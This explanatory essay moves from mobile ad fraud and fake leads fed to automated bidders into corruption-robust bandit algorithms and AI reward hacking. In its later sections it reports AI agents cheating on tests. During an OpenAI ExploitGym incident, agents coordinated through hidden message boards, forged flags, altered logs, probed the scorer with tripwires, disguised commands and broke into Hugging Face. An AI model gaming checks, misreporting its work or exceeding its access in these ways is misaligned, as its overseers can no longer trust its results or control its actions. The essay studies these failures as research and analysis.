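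The SEC was already investigating AppLovin. Bloomberg had reported this on October 6, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Investigates Whether AppLovin's Targeted Advertising Violated Platform Partners' Service Agreements*. The investigation reportedly concerned whether AppLovin had broken its agreements with other platforms to target ads, a different allegation from Edelman's. In February 2026, the SEC described the investigation as "still active and ongoing", according to Babu (2026) in *SEC probe involving AppLovin still active, Bloomberg News reports*. The SEC had not specified the scope or accused AppLovin of wrongdoing.

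### Who gains from high counts

Fraud can last for years partly because many of the people who could expose it would lose by doing so. Suppose an app maker buys five million installs at $2 each, 30% of them fraudulent. It also pays its agency 10% of the ad spending and its measurement partner $0.07 for each install counted. Then someone finds the fraud, and the app maker stops paying for the fraudulent installs.

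| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Networks' revenue | $10 million | $7 million |
| Agency's fee | $1 million | $0.7 million |
| Measurement partner's fee | $350,000 | $245,000 |
| Installs the growth team can report | 5 million | 3.5 million |

The app maker saves $3.4 million without losing a customer. But its *growth team*, the employees responsible for bringing in users, has to explain why installs fell by 30% and why its earlier results were wrong. Fetch's account of Uber fits this pattern, since the objections came from a new team with no past results to defend. However, that account comes from one side of a lawsuit.

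Fou partly blames advertisers, who demand more installs than there are people to supply them. Seufert thinks agencies are the most likely to come to depend on large numbers of cheap installs, because these keep clients happy. He considers startups that have just raised money easy targets, since they can't judge the agency's work if they have no marketing experts of their own.

Networks may have more reason to fight fraud than the table suggests. *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (Mungamuru and Weis, 2008) uses an economic model of the market to conclude that ad networks have an incentive to combat fraud aggressively. This seems most plausible where advertisers can tell which networks are clean and move their money to them. Uber spent tens of millions of dollars before it was confident that it could tell which networks were clean.

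*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, a more recent paper, models a network that chooses its fraud detection settings and its payments to publishers together to maximize its profit. Such a network would stop tightening its filters once catching another fake lowered its profit. The advertiser might well prefer stricter filters.

Measurement companies that sell fraud detection gain from alarm about fraud as well as from high counts. Kochava, an expert witness for Uber, advertises that its work on the case helped recover "over $6 million in damages". The money came from a settlement in which Phunware denied wrongdoing. Seufert warns that alarm could also hurt the measurement companies, because advertisers scared away from smaller networks move their money to Facebook and Google, which have less need of an outside company to assign credit.

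An advertiser can avoid both biases by paying an auditor a fixed fee, regardless of the number of installs or the amount of fraud found. Like the homeowner in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, the advertiser would then rely on someone to work carefully without extra pay.

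## Training an automated bidder on credited conversions

An automated bidder learns from *conversions*, the credited actions an advertiser wants more of, such as installs, purchases or *leads* (the contact details of people who have asked about a product). It acts on unchecked conversion figures in every auction, months or years before any audit or lawsuit. If some of the conversions are fake, the bidder moves money towards whoever is faking them.

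### How the bidder sets a price

The advertiser gives the bidder a goal, such as getting as many leads as possible, and limits such as a budget and a target for the average cost per lead. The bidder then decides what to offer each time an ad slot comes up for auction. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, derive the best bid for auctions in which nobody gains by misstating what a slot is worth to them. It is

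*b* = *k* × *v*,

where *v* is the number of conversions the bidder expects from the ad, and *k* is a multiplier that stays the same across auctions. If the budget isn't the limiting factor, *k* is at least the target cost per conversion, because cheap conversions can make up for expensive ones. With a target of $25 per lead, the bidder offers at least $0.50 for a click that it expects to produce a lead 2% of the time, and at least $5 if it expects one 20% of the time.

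A machine learning model predicts *v* from past conversions. Google's *About Smart Bidding* explains that its bidder considers the device, the time of day and, for display ads, the site where the ad will appear. This works well when the conversions are real, but the formula counts fake leads the same as real ones, so a placement that fakes leads gets higher bids. Newer systems are built for the same goal. *TUGB* (2026), for example, proposes a generative AI bidder that maximizes expected conversions within a budget and a target cost.

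Unlike an AI model that games its own score, the bidder fakes nothing. It pays other people who do.

### A puzzle app and a bot farm

Abe (2026), in *I spent $220 on Google app ads*, describes how this seems to have happened to Dayzle, a small puzzle app. The campaign had a cost target of $1.50 per install and spent almost nothing for the first few days because Google couldn't find installs that cheap. When Abe removed the cost target, the campaign spent CA$80 in a day, twice its daily budget, and Google reported 21 installs. Twenty came from phones running an old version of the app that the Play store no longer supplied. Each of these phones opened the app only once and spent no time on any screen.

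Over two weeks, Google billed for 56 installs. Abe found that 33 of them fitted this pattern and only 13 came from people. The total cost was $220, or $3.93 per billed install and $16.92 per person.

Abe believes a bot farm was watching the shortest video ad and then installing a saved copy of the app. Google credits an install that follows a video view, so each fake install made the farm look like a better place to advertise, and Google sent it more ads. The installs were of an old version of the app, which is strong evidence that they were fake. The feedback loop is Abe's inference, and removing the price target would have increased spending whether or not the loop existed.

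### Offernet's pet insurance leads

The marketing company Offernet reported a similar case in August 2026 from its analysis of a pet insurance campaign, in Bizcommunity's *AI is optimising for ad fraud… because you told it to* and PressPortal's *AI-driven ad optimisation is rewarding conversion-event fraud via hidden Android app activity*. At one stage, a group of placements in other companies' mobile apps supplied about 70% of the leads, at a fraction of the usual cost of leads from Facebook's feed. Some of these placements had conversion rates of 15% to 25%.

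The agents who phoned the leads gave the first warning. Some people told them they had never asked about pet insurance. Others had no pet, although the form submitted in their name said they did. Many of the doubtful leads had arrived between about 11pm and 6am, when these people's phones were probably idle or charging. Offernet concluded that an app could turn someone into a lead without showing them the ad.

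The phone calls are the best evidence because they come from outside the advertising system. People might deny an enquiry to get rid of a salesperson, but they have little reason to invent a pet on a form. The timing is weaker evidence because those seven hours are 29% of the day and some people do shop for insurance at night. The figure is most useful when compared with the hours at which confirmed customers apply.

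This single case doesn't show how common such fraud is, and Offernet sells measurement, including Touchpoint, a product that follows leads through to later revenue. PressPortal's *Offernet Uses VeriNET to Guard Client Media Budgets from Ad Fraud* (2026) also promotes Offernet's fraud-checking service, whose full rules the company keeps secret. In a follow-up article, Bizcommunity's *The cheapest lead may be the most expensive lead you ever buy*, Offernet argues that ad platforms optimize for the outcome advertisers give them, even if it is a poor proxy for what the business needs.

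### More leads and fewer customers

A hypothetical campaign shows how misleading an advertiser's dashboard can be. The advertiser has $10,000, which buys 20,000 clicks at $0.50 each. Placement A turns 2% of clicks into leads, all of them real. The dashboard shows leads from 20% of Placement B's clicks, but only 0.2% of those clicks produce a real lead.

| Share of budget spent at B | Reported leads | Cost per reported lead | Real leads | Cost per real lead |
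|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | $25.00 | 400 | $25.00 |
| 70% | 2,920 | $3.42 | 148 | $67.57 |
| All | 4,000 | $2.50 | 40 | $250.00 |

Moving 70% of the budget to B cuts the reported cost per lead by 86%, but it also cuts the number of real leads by 63%. B doesn't need to fake this many leads. If it faked leads from only 1.9% of its clicks, it would report a conversion rate of 2.1%, which is slightly better than A's and wouldn't look suspicious.

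Comparing leads with sales would reveal the problem, but a crude correction could make it worse. *AiAds* (2019), which describes a bidding system for search ads, calculates the most an advertiser should pay per lead as

sale value × sale rate / (1 + *γ*),

where the sale rate is the share of leads that buy and *γ* is the profit the advertiser wants per dollar of advertising. Suppose a sale is worth $500, one real lead in ten buys, and *γ* is 1. The limit is then $25. With 70% of the budget at B, an average of 14.8 of the 2,920 leads buy, and the limit falls to $1.27. If the advertiser sets $1.27 as the new target for the whole campaign, the bidder lowers its offers everywhere but still bids ten times as much at B as at A. It would probably lose A's clicks first.

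Fake leads can also affect campaigns that never paid for them. Google's bidder can learn from all of an advertiser's campaigns, and Aggarwal and colleagues note that prediction models can train on data from many advertisers. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) studies a simpler learning problem and finds that when *N* learners pool all their observations, one corrupted observation can do *N* times the damage.

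### Learning from partly false feedback

Computer scientists study a simplified version of the bidder's problem called a *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. A learner has *K* options, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward. In each of *T* rounds it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Its *regret* is how much less it earns than it would by always picking the best arm. Here the arms are placements, the rounds are clicks and the rewards are leads.

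One standard method tries the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average reward is clearly below another's. Because it does this early, a few false rewards at the start can make it drop the best arm. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme set out to fix this in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), with click fraud as their first example. In that example, a bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a particular ad but never clicks it, so the ad looks unpopular and the system shows a competitor's ad instead.

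In their model, each arm *a* has a true reward *s*ₜ(*a*) between 0 and 1 in round *t*, and an adversary may change it to *r*ₜ(*a*). The total corruption is the largest change in each round, added up over all rounds, and the model assumes that it stays within some limit *C*:

Σₜ maxₐ |*r*ₜ(*a*) − *s*ₜ(*a*)| ≤ *C*.

A fake lead changes a 0 to a 1, so it adds 1 to the total.

The algorithm runs about log *T* copies of the standard method side by side. Copy number *ℓ* gets a turn with a probability of about 2^(−*ℓ*), so the slower copies see few of the false rewards. When a slow copy drops an arm, all the faster copies have to drop it too. The algorithm doesn't need to know *C*, and with probability 1 − *δ* its regret is at most of the order of

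Σ [(*KC* log(*KT*/*δ*) + log *T*) / Δ(*a*)] × log(*KT*/*δ*).

The sum covers every arm except the best, and Δ(*a*) is the gap between arm *a*'s average reward and the best arm's. Without corruption, regret grows very slowly, roughly with the square of log *T*. Corruption makes the bound grow in proportion to *C*, and Lykouris and colleagues prove that this linear growth is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically on clean data.

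Later work made the bound much smaller. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that the regret in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) is on the order of *KC* + Σ 1/Δ(*a*), ignoring logarithmic factors, so small gaps no longer multiply the effect of corruption.

### When the fakes never stop

These guarantees are useful against an attack of limited size, such as one by a saboteur who fools the learner early and then stops. But the owner of placement B earns money from every click, so it has a reason to keep faking leads for as long as the bidder keeps buying.

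If 19.8% of B's clicks carry a fake lead, *C* is 0.198*T*, or 396,000 after two million clicks. The worst the bidder can do is spend everything at B, which loses 36,000 real leads. With two arms, even the improved bound only promises a regret below about 792,000, which is 22 times the worst possible result. Running the campaign for longer doesn't help, because both numbers grow at the same rate. If B had faked 1,000 leads and then stopped, the bound would be a little over 2,000, far below 36,000. (These figures ignore the bound's constants and logarithms.)

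The original guarantee also counts rewards after the adversary has changed them, so a fake lead counts as a success. Lykouris and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when only true rewards count, because the two totals differ by at most *C*. That difference is harmless when *C* is small, but when a steady share of leads is fake, it is as large as the total fraud.

A better algorithm can't solve this using the same data. Suppose one arm always returns 1 and the other 0, and an adversary makes them look identical for *C* rounds. The learner can only guess, so it loses *C*/2 on average, and if the adversary never stops, it loses half the reward it could have earned. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, study rewards that an adversary replaces with a fixed probability, and conclude that the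 data can only partly identify each arm's true average. A bidder that knew up to 20% of clicks at any placement might carry a fake lead could conclude only that B's true rate was between 0% and 20%, no matter how many clicks it observed.

### Robust ranking

*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) extends this research to ranked lists, such as restaurants on Yelp. In its model, a user reads down the list and clicks the first appealing item, while bots and click farms falsify some of the feedback. The paper's method, M²UCB-V, divides an item's feedback into blocks and takes the median of each, which for yes-or-no data is the majority answer. It then averages the medians and calculates the click rate that would produce that average. A burst of fake feedback that corrupts a few blocks has little effect on the result.

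The regret is at most on the order of *KC* + *K* log *T*/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between an item that belongs on the list and one that doesn't. Without corruption, this bound matches the best possible rate. In representative experiments, regret after 40,000 rounds was 92% to 99.6% lower than with four earlier methods.

But M²UCB-V wouldn't protect the advertiser from B. If it used blocks of three clicks, leads would be the majority in 10.4% of blocks at B's reported rate of 20%. The last step would correctly convert that figure back to 20%, so the estimate wouldn't change. Medians filter out fakes that are concentrated in a few blocks, but B's are spread through all of them. A regret term proportional to *C* is still the standard benchmark in this field, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026).

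### Reporting which leads were real

The advertiser can give the bidder information that the clicks don't contain. Offernet's checks include whether the phone number works, whether the person confirms the enquiry, and whether they buy and later cancel. If the advertiser reports only confirmed leads as conversions, B's conversion rate falls to 0.2%, and the bidder offers a tenth as much at B as at A.

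The advertiser only needs to phone a sample of leads to check this. B is worse than A if fewer than 10% of B's leads are real. If the advertiser phones 29 randomly chosen leads from B and all are fake, it can be 95% confident that the real share is below 10%. If 1% of B's leads are real, all 29 will be fake about three times in four.

Later outcomes take longer to observe and are rarer. Google recommends judging results over a period with at least 30 conversions. At A, 30 leads cost $750, but if one lead in ten buys, 30 purchases cost $7,500. In the meantime, the bidder has to rely on predictions. *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) treats the target cost as a soft limit because an advertiser can determine its true cost per conversion only after the bidding has ended.

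Abe changed the Dayzle campaign's goal from opening the app to winning a puzzle. A win is harder to fake, but AI-run bots already finish advanced game levels and could probably win puzzles too.

### Bidding on what the ad adds

A confirmed customer may still be someone who would have come anyway. *Incrementality bidding* addresses this by rewarding the bidder only for the extra conversions an ad causes. Suppose a lead is worth $25 to the advertiser:

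| | Chance of a lead with the ad | Chance without it | Ordinary bid | Incremental bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person searching for the brand | 10% | 9.6% | $2.50 | $0.10 |
| Person new to the brand | 2% | 0.4% | $0.50 | $0.40 |

An ordinary bidder offers five times as much for the first person, while an incremental bidder offers four times as much for the second.

Badanidiyuru, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Reward*, design a system that learns these effects while it bids. In their model, the advertiser has up to *H* chances to show ads to each user. If the user last saw one of its ads *ℓ* chances ago, the expected profit from bidding *b* at chance *h* is

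*F*ₕ(*b*) × (*β*ₕ(*ℓ*)*v* − *p*ₕ(*b*)).

Here *F*ₕ(*b*) is the probability of winning the auction, *β*ₕ(*ℓ*) is the number of extra conversions the ad causes, *v* is now the value of one conversion, and *p*ₕ(*b*) is the average price when the bid wins. An ad shown too soon after the previous one may have a small *β*, so the bidder should offer little for it.

Learning *β* is difficult because conversions arrive late and several ads may have contributed to each one. The algorithm separates the ads' effects by assuming that each fades along a known type of curve. Over *T* users, the algorithm's total loss compared with the best policy is at most on the order of *H*²√*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per user shrinks as *T* grows.

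The model treats the conversion rate as the sum of the effects of the ads shown, with no term for people who would convert without any ads. An advertiser can therefore use the model to divide credit among its own ads, but to deal with stolen organic installs, the advertiser would have to add that term and estimate it with a holdout.

The model also treats every recorded conversion as real. If B faked leads, they would look incremental, just as invented installs do in a holdout test, and the bidder would still send B money. An advertiser that faces fake leads as well as stolen credit therefore also has to check that its leads are real.

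### Excluding placements and slowing the money

An advertiser that catches B can exclude it. This stops the loss immediately, but the people behind B can move to a new app. B's fake leads also stay in the training data. If the bidder has learned from them that Android phones convert well at 3am, it may keep overpaying for similar traffic elsewhere, so the advertiser should remove those leads too.

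A cap on how fast the bidder can shift budget between placements limits the damage a bad placement does before anyone detects it. Suppose the advertiser spends $10,000 a week and needs four weeks to find out which leads are real. Without a cap, the bidder puts 70% of the budget into B from the first week and spends $28,000 there over the four weeks. If B's share starts at 5% and can rise by only five percentage points a week, the bidder spends $5,000 there instead. Each dollar moved from A to B loses 0.036 real leads, so the cap saves 828 real leads.

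The slow copies in the algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues similarly limit early damage, but they learn from the same false leads and would eventually choose B too. A cap helps only if someone checks the leads in the meantime.

The cap also loses leads when a placement is as good as it looks. If all of B's leads were real, each dollar moved there would gain 0.36 leads, and the advertiser would get 8,280 fewer leads with the cap. With these numbers, the cap is worthwhile only if B is at least 91% likely to be fraudulent. If B reported a rate of 2.5%, the break-even probability would be 22%, because the advertiser would gain much less by moving money there quickly. A cap therefore suits small, believable improvements. When a placement looks ten times better than the rest, the advertiser should phone some of its leads the same day.

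## How AI models game the scores they are trained and tested on

An automated bidder wastes money on fakes made by other people, but an AI model trained on a score can also learn to make fakes itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer sets a model tasks, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. That includes any *reward hacking*, where the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. In a 2016 example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect bonus targets instead of finishing the race.

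### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare *policies*, which are complete rules for what a system does in each situation. Let *J*₁(π) be the true reward that policy π earns on average, and *J*₂(π) the proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

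*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Policy π scores higher than policy π′ but does less good, so training a model to switch from π′ to π would raise its score and do harm.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

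Even the second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, so its average score and its worth are both 0.6. If it instead cleans the kitchen every time and the attic half the time, its average score falls to 0.5 but its worth rises to 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random mixture of actions is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

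Nearly every proxy in use is therefore hackable, so the definition can't separate good ones from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative, because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful step exists, whether or not training would take it. In an earlier experiment they cite, researchers built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

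*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. It starts from a *base policy*, such as the way people normally drive, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it achieves less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally, but a system that maximizes average speed can leave commuters worse off than before. The definition would also cover the case of the advertiser that moved its whole budget to placement B and went from 400 real leads to 40.

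### Gaming the score or tampering with it

A model can exploit something the score leaves out, as the boat did, or corrupt the process that produces the score, which is called *reward tampering*. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary between it and other reward hacking imprecise, since a reward could in principle penalize tampering.

Credit theft and fabrication differ in another way, by whether there is a real result. An AI model can do either one with or without tampering:

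| | Real result, undeserved credit | No real result |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | A model copies a published answer to a test question | A model writes a program that works only on the tested inputs |
| Tampering | A model copies the answer and edits its log to hide this | A model stops the clock that times its program |
| Closest advertising case | Network B's ads on searches for the app's name (no tampering), click injection (tampering) | Paying people to open an app once (no tampering), install spoofing (tampering) |

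Securing the scoring system helps only against tampering. A program that works only on the tested inputs still earns a perfect score, and the system records that score accurately, just as the phone of a user paid to install an app accurately reports the install.

### When the score rises and the work gets worse

No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate it, and use the prediction as the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when developers train a model heavily to maximize such a proxy score. They needed to know the true reward throughout, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains. As training continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while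 the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

They tracked this against *K*, a measure of how far training has moved the model's answers from those it gave at the start. The gold reward initially grows with the square root of *K*. A simple curve with this shape is

true reward = *α*√*K* − *βK*.

If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when *K* is 25 and falls to zero when *K* is 100. It is 1.6 at both *K* = 4 and *K* = 64. A developer who sees only the proxy, which is much higher at 64, would choose the later model and get no benefit from the extra training.

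*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. Reward models themselves are still easy to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight open-source reward models pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the scoring. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models weren't always better, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories.

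Reward models did much worse on some tricks than on average. When the altered answer had its hedges removed, one reward model preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs. This matters more than the average because training tends to make a model repeat whichever trick scores best.

### How often current models cheat

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the setup of the task. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed they knew users didn't want them. A clearer explanation of the task would therefore probably not have been enough to prevent this.

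*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested this more systematically by planting optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. In one kind of task, the training data contained near-copies of the test examples, so a system could do well on the test without learning anything useful. All seven AI agents took some of the shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of cheating, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Five of the agents cheated more than half the time. Half of the runs included a warning against strategies that wouldn't work on new data, but this didn't reliably reduce the cheating.

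The rates depend heavily on what counts as cheating. On tasks where the data contained nothing to learn, the rate was only 16.3%, even though agents frequently looked up the test answers and used them to choose between solutions. The judges were told not to count this as reward hacking if the final solution did not carry over the leaked answers and scored near chance on held-out data.

A hacking rate also depends on its denominator. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts only test cases in which a hack is possible. If ten tasks in a hundred have a loophole and a model exploits five of them, its hacking rate is 50% by this method but 5% if all tasks are counted. For reasons like these, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, warns against pooling rates from different tests.

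Comparisons within one test are more informative. The survey reports that on a test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time. This suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the cheating, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one test.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes on five sets of tasks for AI agents. It compared models from the same company on tasks that all of them had apparently passed. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, newer models generally cheated more than older ones. But the study did not give the models equal access to the internet or to earlier versions of the code, where agents can find solutions, so some of the increase could reflect better opportunities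 to cheat.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string called a *flag*. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

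METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research, traces the break-in to agents that had been given impossible tasks. On July 8, one of them began leaving messages in a shared store of software packages, where other agents found them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any agent could produce the right answer without exploiting anything. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

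The agents kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and retrieved its public grading code, both of which described a second condition, that the flag must come from the intended vulnerability. This is an attribution check, because it tests whether the agent's work on the vulnerability caused the result. The agents had real flags but needed to fake how they had obtained them, much as an ad network that steals credit for a real install needs to fake a click.

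METR describes agents trying to replace the target program with one they could exploit, alter the logs of their own actions, and interfere with the grading itself. The agents called any agent that had already seen a flag "poisoned", because the log would show where the flag came from, and some warned newcomers not to look at it.

Agents set up tripwires that would send information to the message board after an agent submitted its answer, so they could learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that they recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs and set off the tripwires. Agents also found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. METR saw this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

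About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and accounts of their motive differ. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI first said, in July, that the models wanted the test solutions. In August, OpenAI still said that wanting to look up solutions was a primary motive. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning. METR's explanation fits better with OpenAI's own report that most of the agents already had the correct flag.

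OpenAI's internal version of the grader didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so submitting the reverse-engineered one would have been enough. In OpenAI's words, the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score." They were responding to the scoring rule they expected, which was stricter than the one OpenAI used. But OpenAI's rule would have recorded a copied flag as evidence of hacking skill.

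Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13 and did not examine a later episode in which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The tests ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its coding product could cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore good evidence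 of what such models can do under pressure to score well, but not of how often OpenAI's customers would see such behavior.

### How training rewards cheating

OpenAI also searched its training records for the origins of this behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a security flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, and it submitted that copy. The scoring program gave it a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely.

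In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website and make the post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the computer, used this to change the time, and again earned a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the break-in. Nobody had set out to teach this, but some tasks were faulty and were scored only on the final result.

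Training can quickly make a rare cheat common. As a simplified example, suppose a model cheats in one attempt in 1,000 and the cheat always works, while honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. If each round of training makes a behavior more common in proportion to how often it succeeds, cheating grows to about 4% of attempts after three rounds and 58% after six. On an impossible task, honest attempts never succeed, so training rewards only cheating.

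Developers can penalize a model when a detector catches it cheating, but the model may learn to evade the detector rather than stop cheating.

### Where the comparison with fraudsters breaks down

Ad fraud is arguably a misleading guide to how AI models game their scores. Fraudsters want money before any advertiser offers to pay them, and they choose fraud because it pays better than the alternatives. A model doesn't start training with a plan like that. Its tendency to cheat comes largely from the scores its developer gave it, so the developer is partly creating the cheating it then has to catch.

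Many remedies for ad fraud, such as delayed payment and lawsuits, work because the fraudster stands to lose money. A model has no money at risk and no owner who will keep the reward, so delaying its reward does not by itself deter it from gaming the score.

The July agents were also being tested, not trained, so a higher score would not have reinforced their behavior or earned them money. An ad network usually stops forging clicks when nobody pays for them, but a model can carry a habit from training into situations where it gains nothing. The size of the reward is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will cheat.

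Developers also have far more control than advertisers. They can save a copy of a model, rerun the same test thousands of times with one change, read the model's written reasoning and retrain it. Uber couldn't rerun its 2016 campaign with different contract terms, and it saw Phunware's internal email only because it went to court. A banned ad network can return under another name, while OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the July activity and locked it away. On this view, a developer that thinks like a fraud investigator will spend its time catching cheats when it should be correcting the training that produces them.

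These differences rule out borrowing the remedies that depend on a cheat's finances. But much of what goes wrong in advertising doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Network B forged no clicks but still took credit for installs it didn't cause, and an automated bidder, which has no motives, can move a budget to fake leads. In both cases, a process tries many options and keeps the ones that score well on a fixed measure, including those that don't serve the goal.

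Training does the same thing, so the comparison helps predict where cheating will appear. Fraudsters concentrated on events that paid well and were easy to fake. OpenAI's agents cheated most where honest work could not succeed and a copied answer looked the same as one the agent had worked out. The search does not require training. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* has one language model rewrite the instructions for another and measures whether the resulting instructions lead to reward hacking.

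Retraining and rerunning work only against hacks that someone has noticed. A developer that reruns a test learns about its loopholes but may miss those in the next test. OpenAI says it has patched a vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still get through. On June 27, after a security alert, its staff found agents using an earlier version of the message board and decided that the test could continue. The new board then operated from July 8 until another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning throughout, but did not understand why their actions mattered until after the break-in.

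The agents' deception also had a narrower target than a fraudster's. A fraudulent ad network has to fool whoever approves the payment, which may be a person. Greenblatt reports that the July agents tried to mislead the automated scorer but seemed only rarely motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious change to a software project with a misleading description.

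## Specifying and auditing a reward for an AI agent

A company that uses an AI agent to answer its customers has to choose a measured result to reward, much as an app advertiser does. The company might train the agent to earn as many points as possible, with one point for each *ticket* (a customer's request for help) that the agent closes and the customer doesn't reopen within seven days.

Some real products work similarly. The software company Intercom charges clients $0.99 for each conversation its support agent, Fin, resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, these resolutions include conversations in which the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who leaves also counts, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained Fin's main model by reinforcement learning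 on real resolution outcomes, though the training reward may be stricter than the billing rule.

### From 850 closures to 180 solved problems

Suppose the imaginary agent handles 1,000 tickets and 850 count as closed. The company phones a random sample of the customers whose tickets were closed and finds that 20% still have the problem, so about 680 problems were solved. The company also gives a random group of 1,000 customers only its existing help pages, and 500 of them solve their problems. The agent therefore added about 180 solved problems.

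| | Per 1,000 tickets | Cost of each at $0.99 per closure |
|---|---|---|
| Counted closures | 850 | $0.99 |
| Solved problems | 680 | $1.24 |
| Extra solved problems | 180 | $4.68 |

The last row is calculated as if all 150 tickets that didn't count stayed unsolved. If 30 of the customers who filed them fixed the problem themselves, the agent's group has 710 solved problems and the effect is 210. The auditors should therefore sample from all the tickets in both groups.

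Of the 170 false closures, suppose 40 customers reopened their tickets after the seven days had passed, 60 phoned or opened a new ticket, and 70 gave up. The late reopenings show how an agent can game the seven-day window. If it can't fix a missing refund, it can tell the customer to allow ten working days. Hardly anyone comes back within seven days, so this reply nearly always earns a point. Since an honest handover to a person earns nothing, training makes the reply more common even if nobody intended it.

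### Causes and signs of a solved problem

A customer's silence is a sign that a problem was solved, but it doesn't help solve the problem. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, work out when rewarding a sign goes wrong. In their example, a software company favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to get the job become more skilled if contributing makes people better engineers. But if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without improving their skill.

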